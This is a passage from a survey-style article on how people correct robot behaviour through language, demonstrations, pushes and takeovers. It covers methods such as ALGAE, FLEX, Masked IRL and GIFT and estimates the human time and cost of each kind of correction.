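| LILAC | The joystick's directions | Nothing |
| Comparative remarks | The reward network | The new reward |
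| QuickLAP | The reward weights | The new weights |
| Vision-language-action model | The instruction | Nothing, unless someone saves the instruction |

Sharma and colleagues describe constraints such as "stay away" as permanent, but their published algorithm starts each task with an empty list. It also draws the cost map only once, when the person speaks. If someone moves the laptop during the task, the robot will keep avoiding the old spot, just as it would if the owner had drawn a circle there. Saving the sentence and reapplying it to a new picture would fix both problems, and Sharma and colleagues show that one sentence can work in many scenes this way.

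A QuickLAP weight applies to a feature rather than a place, so it lasts longer and still holds when the laptop is moved. Mistakes also last longer. If the owner says "stay away" because a painting is drying beside the laptop, the robot may keep avoiding the laptop after the paint is dry.

Robots can also save corrections as text or code. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a system writes a policy from an instruction, runs it and checks each step. If a step fails, a person can say something like "grasp the cup from the top", and the system updates a skill file and rewrites the policy. The experiment tests whether corrections from one task reduce the work needed to teach the next. People teach the robot to stand a cup upright on a table and then a box on a shelf, with and without the saved skills.

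### One sentence, two rewards

Even a sentence that names the laptop can fit more than one reward. Suppose the owner says "keep the cup farther from the laptop", and the robot can choose between two routes:

| Route | Closest straight-line distance | Closest sideways distance |
|---|---|---|
| High over the laptop | 60 cm | 0 cm |
| Low, around the laptop | 40 cm | 40 cm |

The robot should carry the coffee high over the keyboard if "farther" means straight-line distance, or around it if "farther" means sideways distance. Both readings fit the sentence, but only going around protects the laptop from a spill. Sharma and colleagues' system would go around because its map shows the table from above. That happens to be right here, but it would be wrong for someone who wanted the cup lifted clear of an open laptop screen.

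A push can help show which distance the owner cares about. Suppose the cup is 20 centimetres above the middle of the laptop and the owner pushes it 30 centimetres to the side, which increases its straight-line distance from the middle to about 36 centimetres. An owner who cared only about straight-line distance could have got the same increase by lifting the cup 16 centimetres, so the longer sideways push suggests that sideways distance matters.

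Directions are also ambiguous. When people told LILAC to "tilt" or "rotate", some meant from their own point of view and others from the robot's. When a scene contained two objects of the same kind, Sharma and colleagues' system sometimes drew a path to both. The robot could ask which one the person meant, but this takes time, and the person has to notice the question before the robot finishes moving.

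### What is easier to show than to say

Some corrections are hard to put into words. An owner who wants the cup to curve around the laptop, rise slightly over a cable and turn its handle towards the shelf can guide the arm through that motion in a few seconds. Describing it would take several sentences, and the robot would still have to estimate the distances and angles. Cui and colleagues expect language corrections to work poorly when a task requires controlling three or more directions of movement at once. Exact amounts are also hard to convey, since "a little bit" could mean one centimetre or five.

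Other corrections are easier to say than to make by pushing the robot. The push-based method in the second section gave the robot no good way to learn that its owner wanted the cup to move more slowly, but "go slower" worked every time in Sharma and colleagues' tests. Language can also express a condition or a reason, such as "stay away from the laptop when the cup is open". Besides understanding the sentence, the robot needs somewhere to store the condition. QuickLAP would have to store it in the feature from the third section that combines closeness with an open cup.

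## Can language models write and edit the feature set?

The systems in the last section could act on a sentence only if it concerned a quantity that engineers or training data had already covered. A language model can ease this limit by writing the missing feature as a short program that computes a number from the positions of the cup and the laptop.

A language model can also write the whole reward. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) describes a system in which the model writes reward code and people correct it over several rounds. One weakness is that the model can pick the right quantities but combine them badly. In an experiment from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot. The model picked the right three quantities (forward speed, uprightness and torso height), but it penalised the robot for walking faster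 than 1 metre per second or standing taller than 1.2 metres, so the reward discouraged walking.

Searching through many versions of a program gives better code but takes more calls to the language model. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had language models write reward programs from demonstrations alone. Their system finds the states that a program scores badly, shows them to the model, asks for a new version and keeps the best programs. In simulated mazes, robots trained on these rewards succeeded 92% of the time with eight demonstrations per task, compared with 31% for a neural-network method with 2,000. But writing rewards for simulated walking robots took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. On a humanoid, whose state contains many more numbers, neural networks trained on 200 demonstrations did better.

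Several methods for robot arms instead use language to identify which features matter and demonstrations to learn how much they matter. This is easier for people, since an owner can mention the laptop in one sentence, but few owners could say that closeness to it should have a weight of −0.8.

### Adding a missing feature

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, a method that finds missing features by comparing two trajectories. Suppose the owner demonstrates a route around the laptop, but the robot has only a height feature and plans to go straight across. ALGAE gives the language model GPT-4o both trajectories and a description of the scene. It asks the model for one feature that explains why the owner's route was better, and then for code to compute that feature.

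The robot adds the feature to its list, fits the weights to the demonstrations by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and plans again. If the new path still differs too much from the demonstration, the robot repeats the cycle, without the owner ever having to name the laptop.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. Each test left out one feature that mattered. After training, they moved the relevant object and scored the robot's path from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best):

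| Method | Laptop | Table | Cup angle | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Model lists all features at once, demonstrations set the weights | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Model sets both features and weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Learning from the raw state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random path | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

ALGAE did much better than the alternatives on the laptop, but no better on the person than a language model that guessed everything. The second and third rows show that dividing the labour isn't enough. When the model listed every feature at once, it included many irrelevant ones, and weights fitted to demonstrations did no better overall than the model's guesses. ALGAE keeps the list short by asking for one feature at a time and stopping when the path fits. Its lead over the guessed rewards grew on a real four-legged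 robot in a cluttered room, where the language model had listed distances to every object in sight.

In the experiment, though, Peng and colleagues decided when to stop by checking whether the path fitted the demonstration on the true features, which a robot at home wouldn't have. They suggest that a person could judge the fit instead.

### Removing what doesn't matter

Language models can also shorten a feature list that is too long. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) does this for robots that copy demonstrations and have no reward function. Given a request for something to drink water out of, GPT-4 picks the relevant objects and colours from the possible ones. The system then blanks out everything else in the camera image, and the policy learns from what remains.

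Eighteen people also did the task given to GPT-4. In one condition, they typed out the relevant features themselves, choosing from 29 objects and 81 colours and textures. In the other, they corrected a list the model had already filled in. Correcting the list took significantly less time (p < 0.001), and the resulting policies performed about as well. This directly compares people and a language model at choosing features, but nobody had to write any code, and the simulator identified every object perfectly.

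*Masked IRL* applies the same idea to rewards. Its robot carries a mug past a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. For each instruction, a language model marks every number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). The obvious next step is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but a single mistake could then hide the laptop from the reward network altogether. Masked IRL leaves all the numbers in place and adds a penalty to the training loss:

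L_mask = Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

The sum runs over the 19 numbers and all the states in the demonstrations, and r is the network's reward. Suppose the owner says "stay away from the laptop" and the network gives a state a reward of 0.6. If randomly changing one coordinate of the person's position raises the reward to 0.9, the loss goes up by 0.3, so training teaches the network to ignore the person. Changing the laptop's position adds no penalty. If the language model wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, the network can still use the laptop's position when this improves the fit to the demonstrations enough to outweigh the penalty.

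In simulation, both approaches worked well with perfect masks. When the language model wrote the masks, setting numbers to zero worked poorly, especially with more demonstrations. Masked IRL outperformed an earlier method that fed the instruction to the network by up to 15%, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

The masks were less accurate when the instruction was vague. With clear instructions, the model found every relevant number, though 21% of the numbers it marked as relevant were irrelevant. With instructions like "Stay away" or just "Table", that share rose to 47%. The researchers had a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path and work out what the person meant. It was right 76% of the time, and the share of wrongly marked numbers fell to 30%. Demonstrations can therefore help show which features matter, as well as how much they matter.

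### Widening a feature that is too narrow

A robot that has learned to keep coffee away from laptops may still carry it over a phone. GIFT, by Amin and colleagues, fixes this without changing the reward or its features. A language model compares demonstrations with shortest-path trajectories and writes down the likely purpose, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. When a phone appears, the model checks whether it plays the same role as an object from training. If it matches the laptop, the robot calculates its reward as though the phone were a laptop, so the weight learned for laptops also applies to the phone.

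They tested this with more than 50 objects across four simulated tasks, measuring how often the reward picked the trajectory a simulated person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping paper items away from a spill, and by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by description, or by asking a language model without telling it the purpose. Matching by appearance or description can group a paper ring with a diamond ring, even though the paper ring doesn't belong in a drawer for valuables.

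Amin and colleagues warn that the model's summaries vary unpredictably in how general they are. The same demonstrations might produce a summary about protecting laptops, all electronics or everything on the desk, and GIFT has no way to abstain when the model is uncertain.

### Three edits from one sentence

A feature set may omit the laptop, include an irrelevant bowl, or cover laptops but not phones, and it can have several of these faults at once. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, which handles all three. For example, a robot might have only one feature, closeness to a bowl, when its owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

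| Step | What the language model concludes | Features afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Nothing on the list covers the laptop | Bowl, laptop |
| Generalise | The owner wants to protect electronics | Bowl, electronics |
| Mask | The bowl has no bearing on this | Electronics |

The robot then fits the weights to demonstrations as usual. In the masking step, FLEX queries the model about each feature separately because this gave more consistent answers than querying it about the whole list.

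The order matters because each step works on the previous step's output. If FLEX generalised before adding, the new laptop feature would stay narrow until the owner gave another correction. If it masked first, it might respond to "Don't spill on my phone" by discarding an existing laptop feature as irrelevant to phones, when the better edit is to widen that feature to cover both.

Each new or widened feature needs code. FLEX gives the model the feature's name, the layout of the robot's state and two example functions that the researchers wrote. One measures closeness to a book:

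closeness = (1/n) Σ max(0, 0.4 − d)

Here d is the horizontal distance in metres between the robot's hand and a book. The sum runs over all states and all n books, and a book more than 40 centimetres from the hand adds zero. The formula has the same shape as the penalty for a marked circle in the second section, but the circle now moves with the object. The function starts by looking up every object with a given property. To widen a laptop feature, the model can write a version that looks up "electronic" instead of "laptop".

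### Tests on a grid and a simulated arm

The researchers first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid. In one version, the robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle but could ignore a fridge, and the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." They built seven scenarios, one for each combination of faults, and scored the robot's behaviour from 0 to 1:

| Edits needed | FLEX | Only adds (ALGAE) | Only removes, from a full list | Rewrites the list in one go |
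|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add, generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add, mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask, generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while the methods limited to one kind of edit scored as low as 0.43. The last column is the more demanding comparison because that method could make any edit. It used the same language model as FLEX, GPT-4o, but its results varied widely, so breaking the job into steps seems to help.

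The individual steps are less reliable than you would expect from these scores. In separate runs, the model made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If those errors are independent, about one correction in six will include at least one. Since the scores are still high, many of these errors probably do little harm or are repaired by a later step. A newer model would probably make fewer errors.

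The researchers then tested sequences of five corrections on a simulated arm. In the coffee sequence, the objects change between corrections:

| Stage | What the owner says | What the robot should learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Go near the bowl." | Add the bowl, though the owner is mistaken |
| 2 | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add the laptop |
| 3 | "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | Remove the bowl |
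| 4 | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | Nothing new |
| 5 | "Don't spill on my phone too." | Widen the laptop feature to electronics |

In the fourth stage, the phone sits next to the laptop, so a robot with a feature for laptops but not for phones avoids both. Its owner has no reason to complain until someone removes the laptop and the robot carries coffee over the phone. Good behaviour in one scene therefore doesn't show that the features are right.

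FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well on earlier and later stages. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as irrelevant features built up. These results are averages that also include two other sequences, one with a lit candle near flammable objects and one with a bowling ball near fragile ones. The researchers designed the sequences to require every kind of edit, which favours a method that can make them all. The benefit would be smaller for a robot that only ever needs features added.

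### What people did in the study

Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed their own corrections. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the method that only removes features, giving five corrections on a different task for each method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only removes features just for understanding what they wanted (p = 0.031). They did not rate FLEX significantly easier to use than either method.

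Participants watched the motion in simulation because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. They saw a goal trajectory beside the robot's current one and could replay both. The study therefore shows that people can describe a visible difference in words that FLEX can use, but not that they would notice a missing feature in their own kitchen, where they would have no goal trajectory for comparison.

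To test the corrections on a real arm, the researchers combined them with demonstrations that experts had recorded, so the weights didn't come from the participants either. FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence, but an owner at home would have to provide the demonstrations too.

### Does this replace the expert?

Once the robot finds a feature missing, ALGAE can define it without any human input, as Peng and colleagues say, but only after a good deal of earlier human work. For FLEX, people listed the properties of every object, describing the laptop as rectangular, metal and electronic and the bowl as wooden, lightweight, round and dishware. The instructions restrict the model to generalising to properties on these lists. A robot with the same lists couldn't widen a feature to "things that are still wet", because nobody recorded whether a painting was dry.

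The researchers also told the model which entries in the state give the hand's position. Their second example function measures whether the coffee cup is upright, so the model had an expert's answer to copy for that preference. Experts no longer have to predict every feature, but they still supply what the model builds features from.

Outside a simulator, the robot also has to perceive the quantities in that vocabulary. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that follow language, counts it as a weakness that rewards written as code depend on correct code and on privileged information about the scene from a simulator. When Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues moved their method to a real robot, most failures came from the captioning software, which found objects but described them badly. If such software labels a laptop as a book, for example, a program that looks up electronic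 objects won't protect the laptop.

Someone also has to be able to name the quantity a feature should measure. FLEX was tested on rigid objects and slow movements, where a distance or an angle captures most preferences. Its developers expect that tasks involving cloth or fast motion will require more than language. When people can't put what they want into words, as with walking naturally, a language model can suggest plausible measurements, but the owner can't tell it which one is missing.

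Unusual preferences are a different problem, because the features may be easy to name and code. Suppose the owner wants coffee kept away from the wooden bowl because it was their grandmother's, but says only "Not near my bowl." A language model inferring the reason might extend this to all dishware, and the robot would then avoid the saucer it was supposed to put the cup on. The model might also mask the bowl after a later remark about something else, since most people don't mind coffee near a bowl. The FLEX paper acknowledges that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Every goal in its study was one most people share, such as keeping flames away from paper. A better language model would guess common preferences more accurately, but it still wouldn't know about the grandmother unless the owner mentioned her.

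### "Even further away"

FLEX also loses information because it assumes that corrections carry information about features but not about weights. Suppose the robot already has a feature for electronics, and the owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop." FLEX has no feature to add, so it fits the weights to the same demonstrations as before, and the robot takes the same path. The owner has to give a new demonstration to convey the same preference. The FLEX paper lists this as a limitation.

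QuickLAP, from the last section, uses language to adjust weights. In simulated driving, Abi Nader and colleagues found that its error after one correction was smaller than the error after four corrections when language only selected the features, as in FLEX. The simulated people's remarks matched the features unusually well, so the difference may be smaller with real people. Even so, the result suggests that a robot should learn about weights from language when it can. However, QuickLAP needs an engineer to supply the features. A robot could use FLEX to create a laptop feature and QuickLAP to adjust its weight, but neither group tested that combination.

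### Faster to write, and possible to read

Language models greatly reduce human effort for preferences that are common and easy to name. With feature traces, an owner gave about ten careful motions to teach a robot the feature "closeness to a laptop". With FLEX, one typed sentence produces the feature and can extend it to phones, though setting its weight still takes demonstrations.

People can also read the resulting feature list. In the fourth stage of the coffee sequence, nobody could tell from the robot's motion that it would ignore a phone, but anyone who read its feature list would see laptops and no phones. The embeddings and reward networks in earlier sections can't be checked this way.

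Names alone can mislead, so someone may have to read the code as well. Suppose the cup passes the laptop at 50, 10 and 30 centimetres in three successive states. Under the formula above, its closeness is 0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If a phone is lying at the far end of the table, an electronics feature that follows the same formula averages over both devices and gives 0.2. The penalty has halved even though the cup is as close to the laptop, and with several more devices on the table the robot might go back to carrying it over the keyboard. A programmer could spot the division by n in a minute and replace the average with a sum, but most owners would see only the plausible name "distance to electronics".

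## Which kinds of correction scale to many tasks, places and people?

An owner with one robot and one table can use whichever kind of correction is most convenient, but a company with robots in thousands of kitchens also has to consider how often people will repeat the same correction. Pushing the robot takes a few seconds, but it may need another push whenever someone rearranges the table. A correction given as a sentence may work for every arrangement, but engineers first have to build a system that can use it.

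The work and expense fall on different people. Before the robot reaches its owner, experts write features or constraints, and operators or annotators supply training data. Somebody also buys equipment such as a leader arm or a headset, either once for a training centre or once for every home. The owner then spends time watching for when the robot needs a correction and giving it, and may have to do both again in a new room. Methods that save the owner time often need more work from the experts.

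### A simple model of the total

A rough formula for the human time is

total time = B + U × E × K × t

B is the one-time work of building the system, U is the number of users, and E is the number of environments, such as table layouts, in which each user has to correct the robot. K is the number of corrections per environment, and t is the time each correction takes.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people each use the robot with 20 table layouts, and protecting the laptop takes three 15-second pushes per layout. They spend 100 × 20 × 3 × 15 = 90,000 seconds pushing, or 25 hours. Now suppose each person instead gives three 5-second spoken corrections, which carry over between layouts, so E is 1. They spend 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 seconds talking, or 25 minutes. If the language system took 40 hours to build, pushing still takes less time overall. But each user saves 885 seconds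 by talking, so language takes less time overall above about 163 users.

This result depends on the assumption that sentences carry over to new layouts and pushes don't:

| What carries over to new layouts | Pushing, per user | Talking, per user | Users needed for language to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences | 15 minutes | 15 seconds | 163 |
| Neither | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 240 |
| Both | 45 seconds | 15 seconds | 4,800 |
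| Only pushes | 45 seconds | 5 minutes | Never |

All four cases are realistic. A push carries over if it changes the weight on a laptop feature. If the robot uses a sentence only to draw a cost map that it then discards, the sentence doesn't carry over. The table lists no building time for pushes, but someone has to build the laptop feature. If that also takes 40 hours, the building times in the third row cancel, and language is better from the first user.

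Whether a correction carries over can matter more than how fast it is. *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) reports a delay of about 30 seconds between an instruction and the robot's response. Suppose the owner waits that long after every 5-second sentence. If sentences carry over and pushes don't, the number of users needed for language to take less total time than pushes rises only from 163 to 181. If neither carries over, each user spends 35 minutes on language compared with 15 on pushes, so language takes longer for any number of users.

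Correction time multiplies with the number of tasks, just as it does with the number of layouts. If people have to repeat their pushes for ten tasks, the 25 hours become 250. Sharing corrections between people can save even more time. If every owner wants the laptop protected, one person can teach this in all 20 layouts in 15 minutes, and the company can copy the result to every robot.

### How long does feedback take?

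The time people spend on feedback includes waiting for the robot. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues had 15 people teach a robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a box. With one system, people used a keyboard to steer the arm through five demonstrations, and with the other they gave one demonstration and then answered 15 questions about which motion they preferred.

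People thought the robot did the task better after the questions, and they preferred the system with questions for future use (p < 0.05 for both). Many had struggled with the keyboard, but people overall didn't rate the system with questions as significantly easier (p = 0.297). Several complained about the wait, because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes for all 15.

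Engineers can reduce this waiting by doing some of the computation once, beforehand. In later experiments, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 possible questions in advance, so the robot only had to search through them. They also developed a rule under which the robot stops asking questions when another one would not provide enough information to justify asking it.

A demonstration can replace many questions, but extra demonstrations don't always help. In simulations, the robot learned as much from one demonstration and ten questions as from 20 to 35 questions alone. On a simulated arm, where good demonstrations were harder to produce, starting with three demonstrations worked less well than starting with one.

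Answering questions also takes time. For *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 12 people each compared 36 pairs of robot videos in an average of 15.4 minutes, or about 26 seconds per pair. They overlooked details and found it hard to stay focused. The cost model counts every answer as equally good, so it may overstate the quality of later answers in long sessions. Lyu and colleagues built an interface that highlights unusual features and important video frames. In a study with 42 people, it made answers more consistent but slower. By contrast, naming separate aspects made each label faster in the work on Freeform Preference Learning.

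Language systems may also need people to write training sentences. Srivastava, Goodman and Sadigh (2023), in *Generating Language Corrections for Teaching Physical Control Tasks*, paid crowdworkers $14 an hour and collected 2,023 corrections for drawing, simulated parking and body movements. These corrections were meant for human learners, but a robotics team could buy sentences in the same way. The paper doesn't report how long each correction took, but the wages would come to about $236 at 30 seconds each, or about $944 at two minutes each.

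Some of the human-written corrections were hard to follow. One for the parking task was "right hand down, route south", and on that task evaluators preferred the trained model's corrections to the human ones 60% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues also had a language model write three paraphrases of each training sentence, which improved their results without requiring people to write more. Paying people to write sentences is therefore probably a small part of the cost of building a language system, compared with engineers' time.

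### Watching can take longer than correcting

The owner has to be watching the arm to push it at the right moment. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise an arm as it tried to place coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm at any time. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of its attempts for half of the people and 75% for the other half.

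| | Robot that succeeds 25% of the time | Robot that succeeds 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the better robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people instead held it to a higher standard and gave the worse robot the benefit of the doubt. At these rates, a person would correct the worse robot about 43 times and the better one about 20 times, which is almost half as often even though the better robot had only a third as many failures.

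Missed corrections are a particular problem if the robot treats silence as approval. The worse robot would then count about one in nine of its failures as good behaviour.

People usually stepped in about 14 seconds after the robot started moving, except when the robot moved in a way designed to hide its goal. Adding 14 seconds of watching to each 15-second push in the earlier example would raise the total from 25 hours to about 48. The owner also has to watch the attempts that succeed, so as the robot improves, each correction takes more watching, even though fewer are needed. If each attempt takes 15 seconds and one in four fails, the owner watches for one minute per failure. If one in 100 fails, the owner watches for 25 minutes per failure.

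Showing people only part of each attempt can reduce this time. In *VR-DAgger* (2026), the supervisor reviews two-second clips chosen because the robot was uncertain, then decides where to take over. Collecting a corrected trajectory this way took 9.7 to 12.5 seconds on average, compared with 17.4 to 20.5 seconds when people watched full attempts. But choosing clips by uncertainty could miss the mistakes of a robot that is confidently wrong, like the height-only coffee robot in earlier sections.

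Takeovers also vary in quality. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people familiar with teleoperation as they supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, a cue that wouldn't alert them to a robot carrying coffee smoothly over a laptop. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. The number of takeovers is therefore a poor measure of how much useful teaching the robot received.

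### Human hours in large-scale training

Developers often use takeovers to improve one policy that many robots will share, but they report the human effort in different ways, so total hours are hard to compare. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a box-folding policy whose performance was 24% after 10 extra hours of demonstrations. The researchers then ran rounds of correction that each produced 1 to 1.5 hours of data. People controlled the robot for about 30% of the first round, or 18 to 27 minutes.

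In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) taught a robot to hang shirts using 5 hours of human data. Operators first moved the robot back to a familiar position, then showed it how to complete the step. The policy succeeded 78.3% of the time. One earlier project had reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, and another had reached about 64% with about 116 hours. The comparison is rough because those projects used different robots and models, but on the researchers' own robot, the method needed at most half as much data as complete demonstrations. The 5 hours don't include attempts that the robot completed by itself while an operator watched.

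*π*0.6* (2025) reports attempts instead of hours. To teach a robot to assemble boxes, its developers collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts with expert takeovers in each of two rounds. Attempts were limited to ten minutes, so those with takeovers needed at most 60 hours of supervision per round, and probably less. The developers note that takeovers disrupt the robot's work, vary in quality even among experts, and don't improve subtler aspects of performance such as overall speed. They used takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes, and improved a laundry-folding policy without any.

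Recorded hours leave out the time people spend resetting the scene, putting objects back and taking breaks. On a cable-routing task in *Mulligan* (2026), sessions took about three times as long as the recorded robot motion.

The need for takeovers can fall quickly on a single task. In *Recova* (2026), people took over in seven of eight attempts at drawing a mahjong tile in the first round of training, and none of seven in the fourth. In a later 14-minute session with four robot stations, people controlled the robots for 11% of the stations' combined time, or about 6 minutes. On its website, Physical Intelligence describes a warehouse robot that packed orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If this means 96.4% of an eight-hour shift, the robot needed about 17 minutes of help.

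Robots that share a policy can learn from one another's experience. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%, and the online training typically took a few hours. People could take over during training, but much of the data came from the robots working alone.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trains a policy on attempts by up to 96 robots. Experts give demonstrations and corrections at the start, but afterwards people only mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When a robot fails, the system finds similar moments in successful attempts by any of the robots and trains the policy more heavily on what those robots did. This raised the success rate at packing phones from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had not collected any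 of the training data.

Under this system, adding robots doesn't require more expert corrections, though it does require more labels and resets. But like RoboReward's scores, these labels don't show whether the coffee went around the laptop or over it.

*OopsieRecover* (2026) has people explain each takeover and give it a type. The system groups takeovers of the same type and works out one objective for each group. An explanation such as "keep liquids away from electronics" could then make a takeover near one laptop useful in other places.

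### A few rewards for many people

People may agree that a robot should move the coffee to the shelf but disagree about the route. A company could train a separate reward for each owner, but it would have little data for each reward and many rewards to check. If checking one reward took eight hours, checking 100 personal rewards would take 800 hours, while checking five shared ones would take 40. The difference matters most for products such as medical exoskeletons, for which US rules require software validation and risk analysis.

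*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents PREC, which learns one reward for each of a few groups of people with similar preferences. Each person labels short clips of robot behaviour as good or bad. PREC first trains a shared network on everyone's clips, without the labels, to predict how the robot's state will change. It then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose reward best explains their labels and retraining each group's reward on its members' labels.

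Suppose one group wants coffee kept far from laptops and another prefers short routes. The first group's reward gives each of a new owner's labels a probability of 0.8, and the second group's reward gives each one 0.6. If both groups are equally likely at first, four labels make it 76% likely that the owner belongs in the first group, because 0.8⁴ / (0.8⁴ + 0.6⁴) = 0.76. Ten labels raise this to 95%. People outside a group also have a small influence on its reward, so that a small group's reward doesn't depend too heavily on a few labels.

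Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users, who each labelled 50 or 100 clips. Each user gave different weights to three features, such as stability, energy use and regularity of gait. The researchers trained two, three or five rewards. With three or five, users were more satisfied on average than with one reward for everyone or a separate reward for each person. The worst-off 30% of users were also more satisfied. These advantages largely remained when they altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

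Separate rewards did worse here because each had few labels, so they might catch up with more data. Kim and colleagues haven't tested PREC with real human preferences or physical robots. Real preferences may not fall into a few neat groups, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found with sharp utensils. An owner who wants coffee kept away from their grandmother's bowl may not fit any group. The worst-off 30% are nine of the 30 simulated users, so their average could hide one whom the robot serves badly.

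### Comparing the four kinds of correction

Takeovers are particularly useful when a task needs precise movement. In *PathTime-VLA* (2026), training on human corrections raised a robot's successes at a precise insertion task from 9 to 19 out of 20. It raised successes at opening a microwave from 15 to 19, and made no difference on a longer task where the robot already succeeded 19 times. Wang and colleagues found that people who put more effort into pushing a robot tended to correct it more precisely, but the relationship was weak.

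In the table below, M marks a measured result and A marks an argument from how the method works.

| | Spatial labels | Teleoperation | Physical interaction | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Good for places, but can't express tilt (A) | Insertion rose from 9 to 19 out of 20 (M) | Slightly better with more effort (M) | 95% success for "stay away", 20% for "behind" (M) |
| Expertise | Little needed to draw a region (A) | Many people struggled with a keyboard (M) | Little needed after some practice (A) | Little needed for simple requests (A) |
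| Attention | Only while marking the region (A) | People controlled the robot 11% to 52% of the time (M), and had to watch the rest (A) | People missed 3% to 11% of failures (M) | Owners can give some instructions in advance (A) |
| Reuse | Same layout, unless the region follows an object (A) | Similar situations, on any robot with the same policy (A) | New layouts, if the robot has the right feature (A) | New objects and scenes in simulation (M) |
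| Build cost | Drawing tool, tracking and a suitable planner (A) | Control device, plus training data such as 5 hours for hanging shirts (M) | Arm that people can push, and usually features (A) | Language model, and a way to perceive and describe the scene (A) |

The measured entries come from different robots, tasks and people, and none of these studies tested all four kinds of correction on one task. For a fair test, the same people would have to use each kind of correction to protect the same laptop. The researchers would then have to test what the robot does when someone moves the laptop or another person takes over. They would also have to count the time spent building each system and watching the robot.

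All the entries for spatial labels are based on argument rather than measurement. The curve-tracing experiment in the second section didn't measure how long it takes to mark a region. If drawing a circle around the laptop takes 10 seconds, the 100 users in the earlier example would need about 5.6 hours in total to draw a new circle in each of the 20 layouts. If the circle followed the laptop, each user would draw only one, and the total would be about 17 minutes, but someone would first have to build a system that tracks the laptop.
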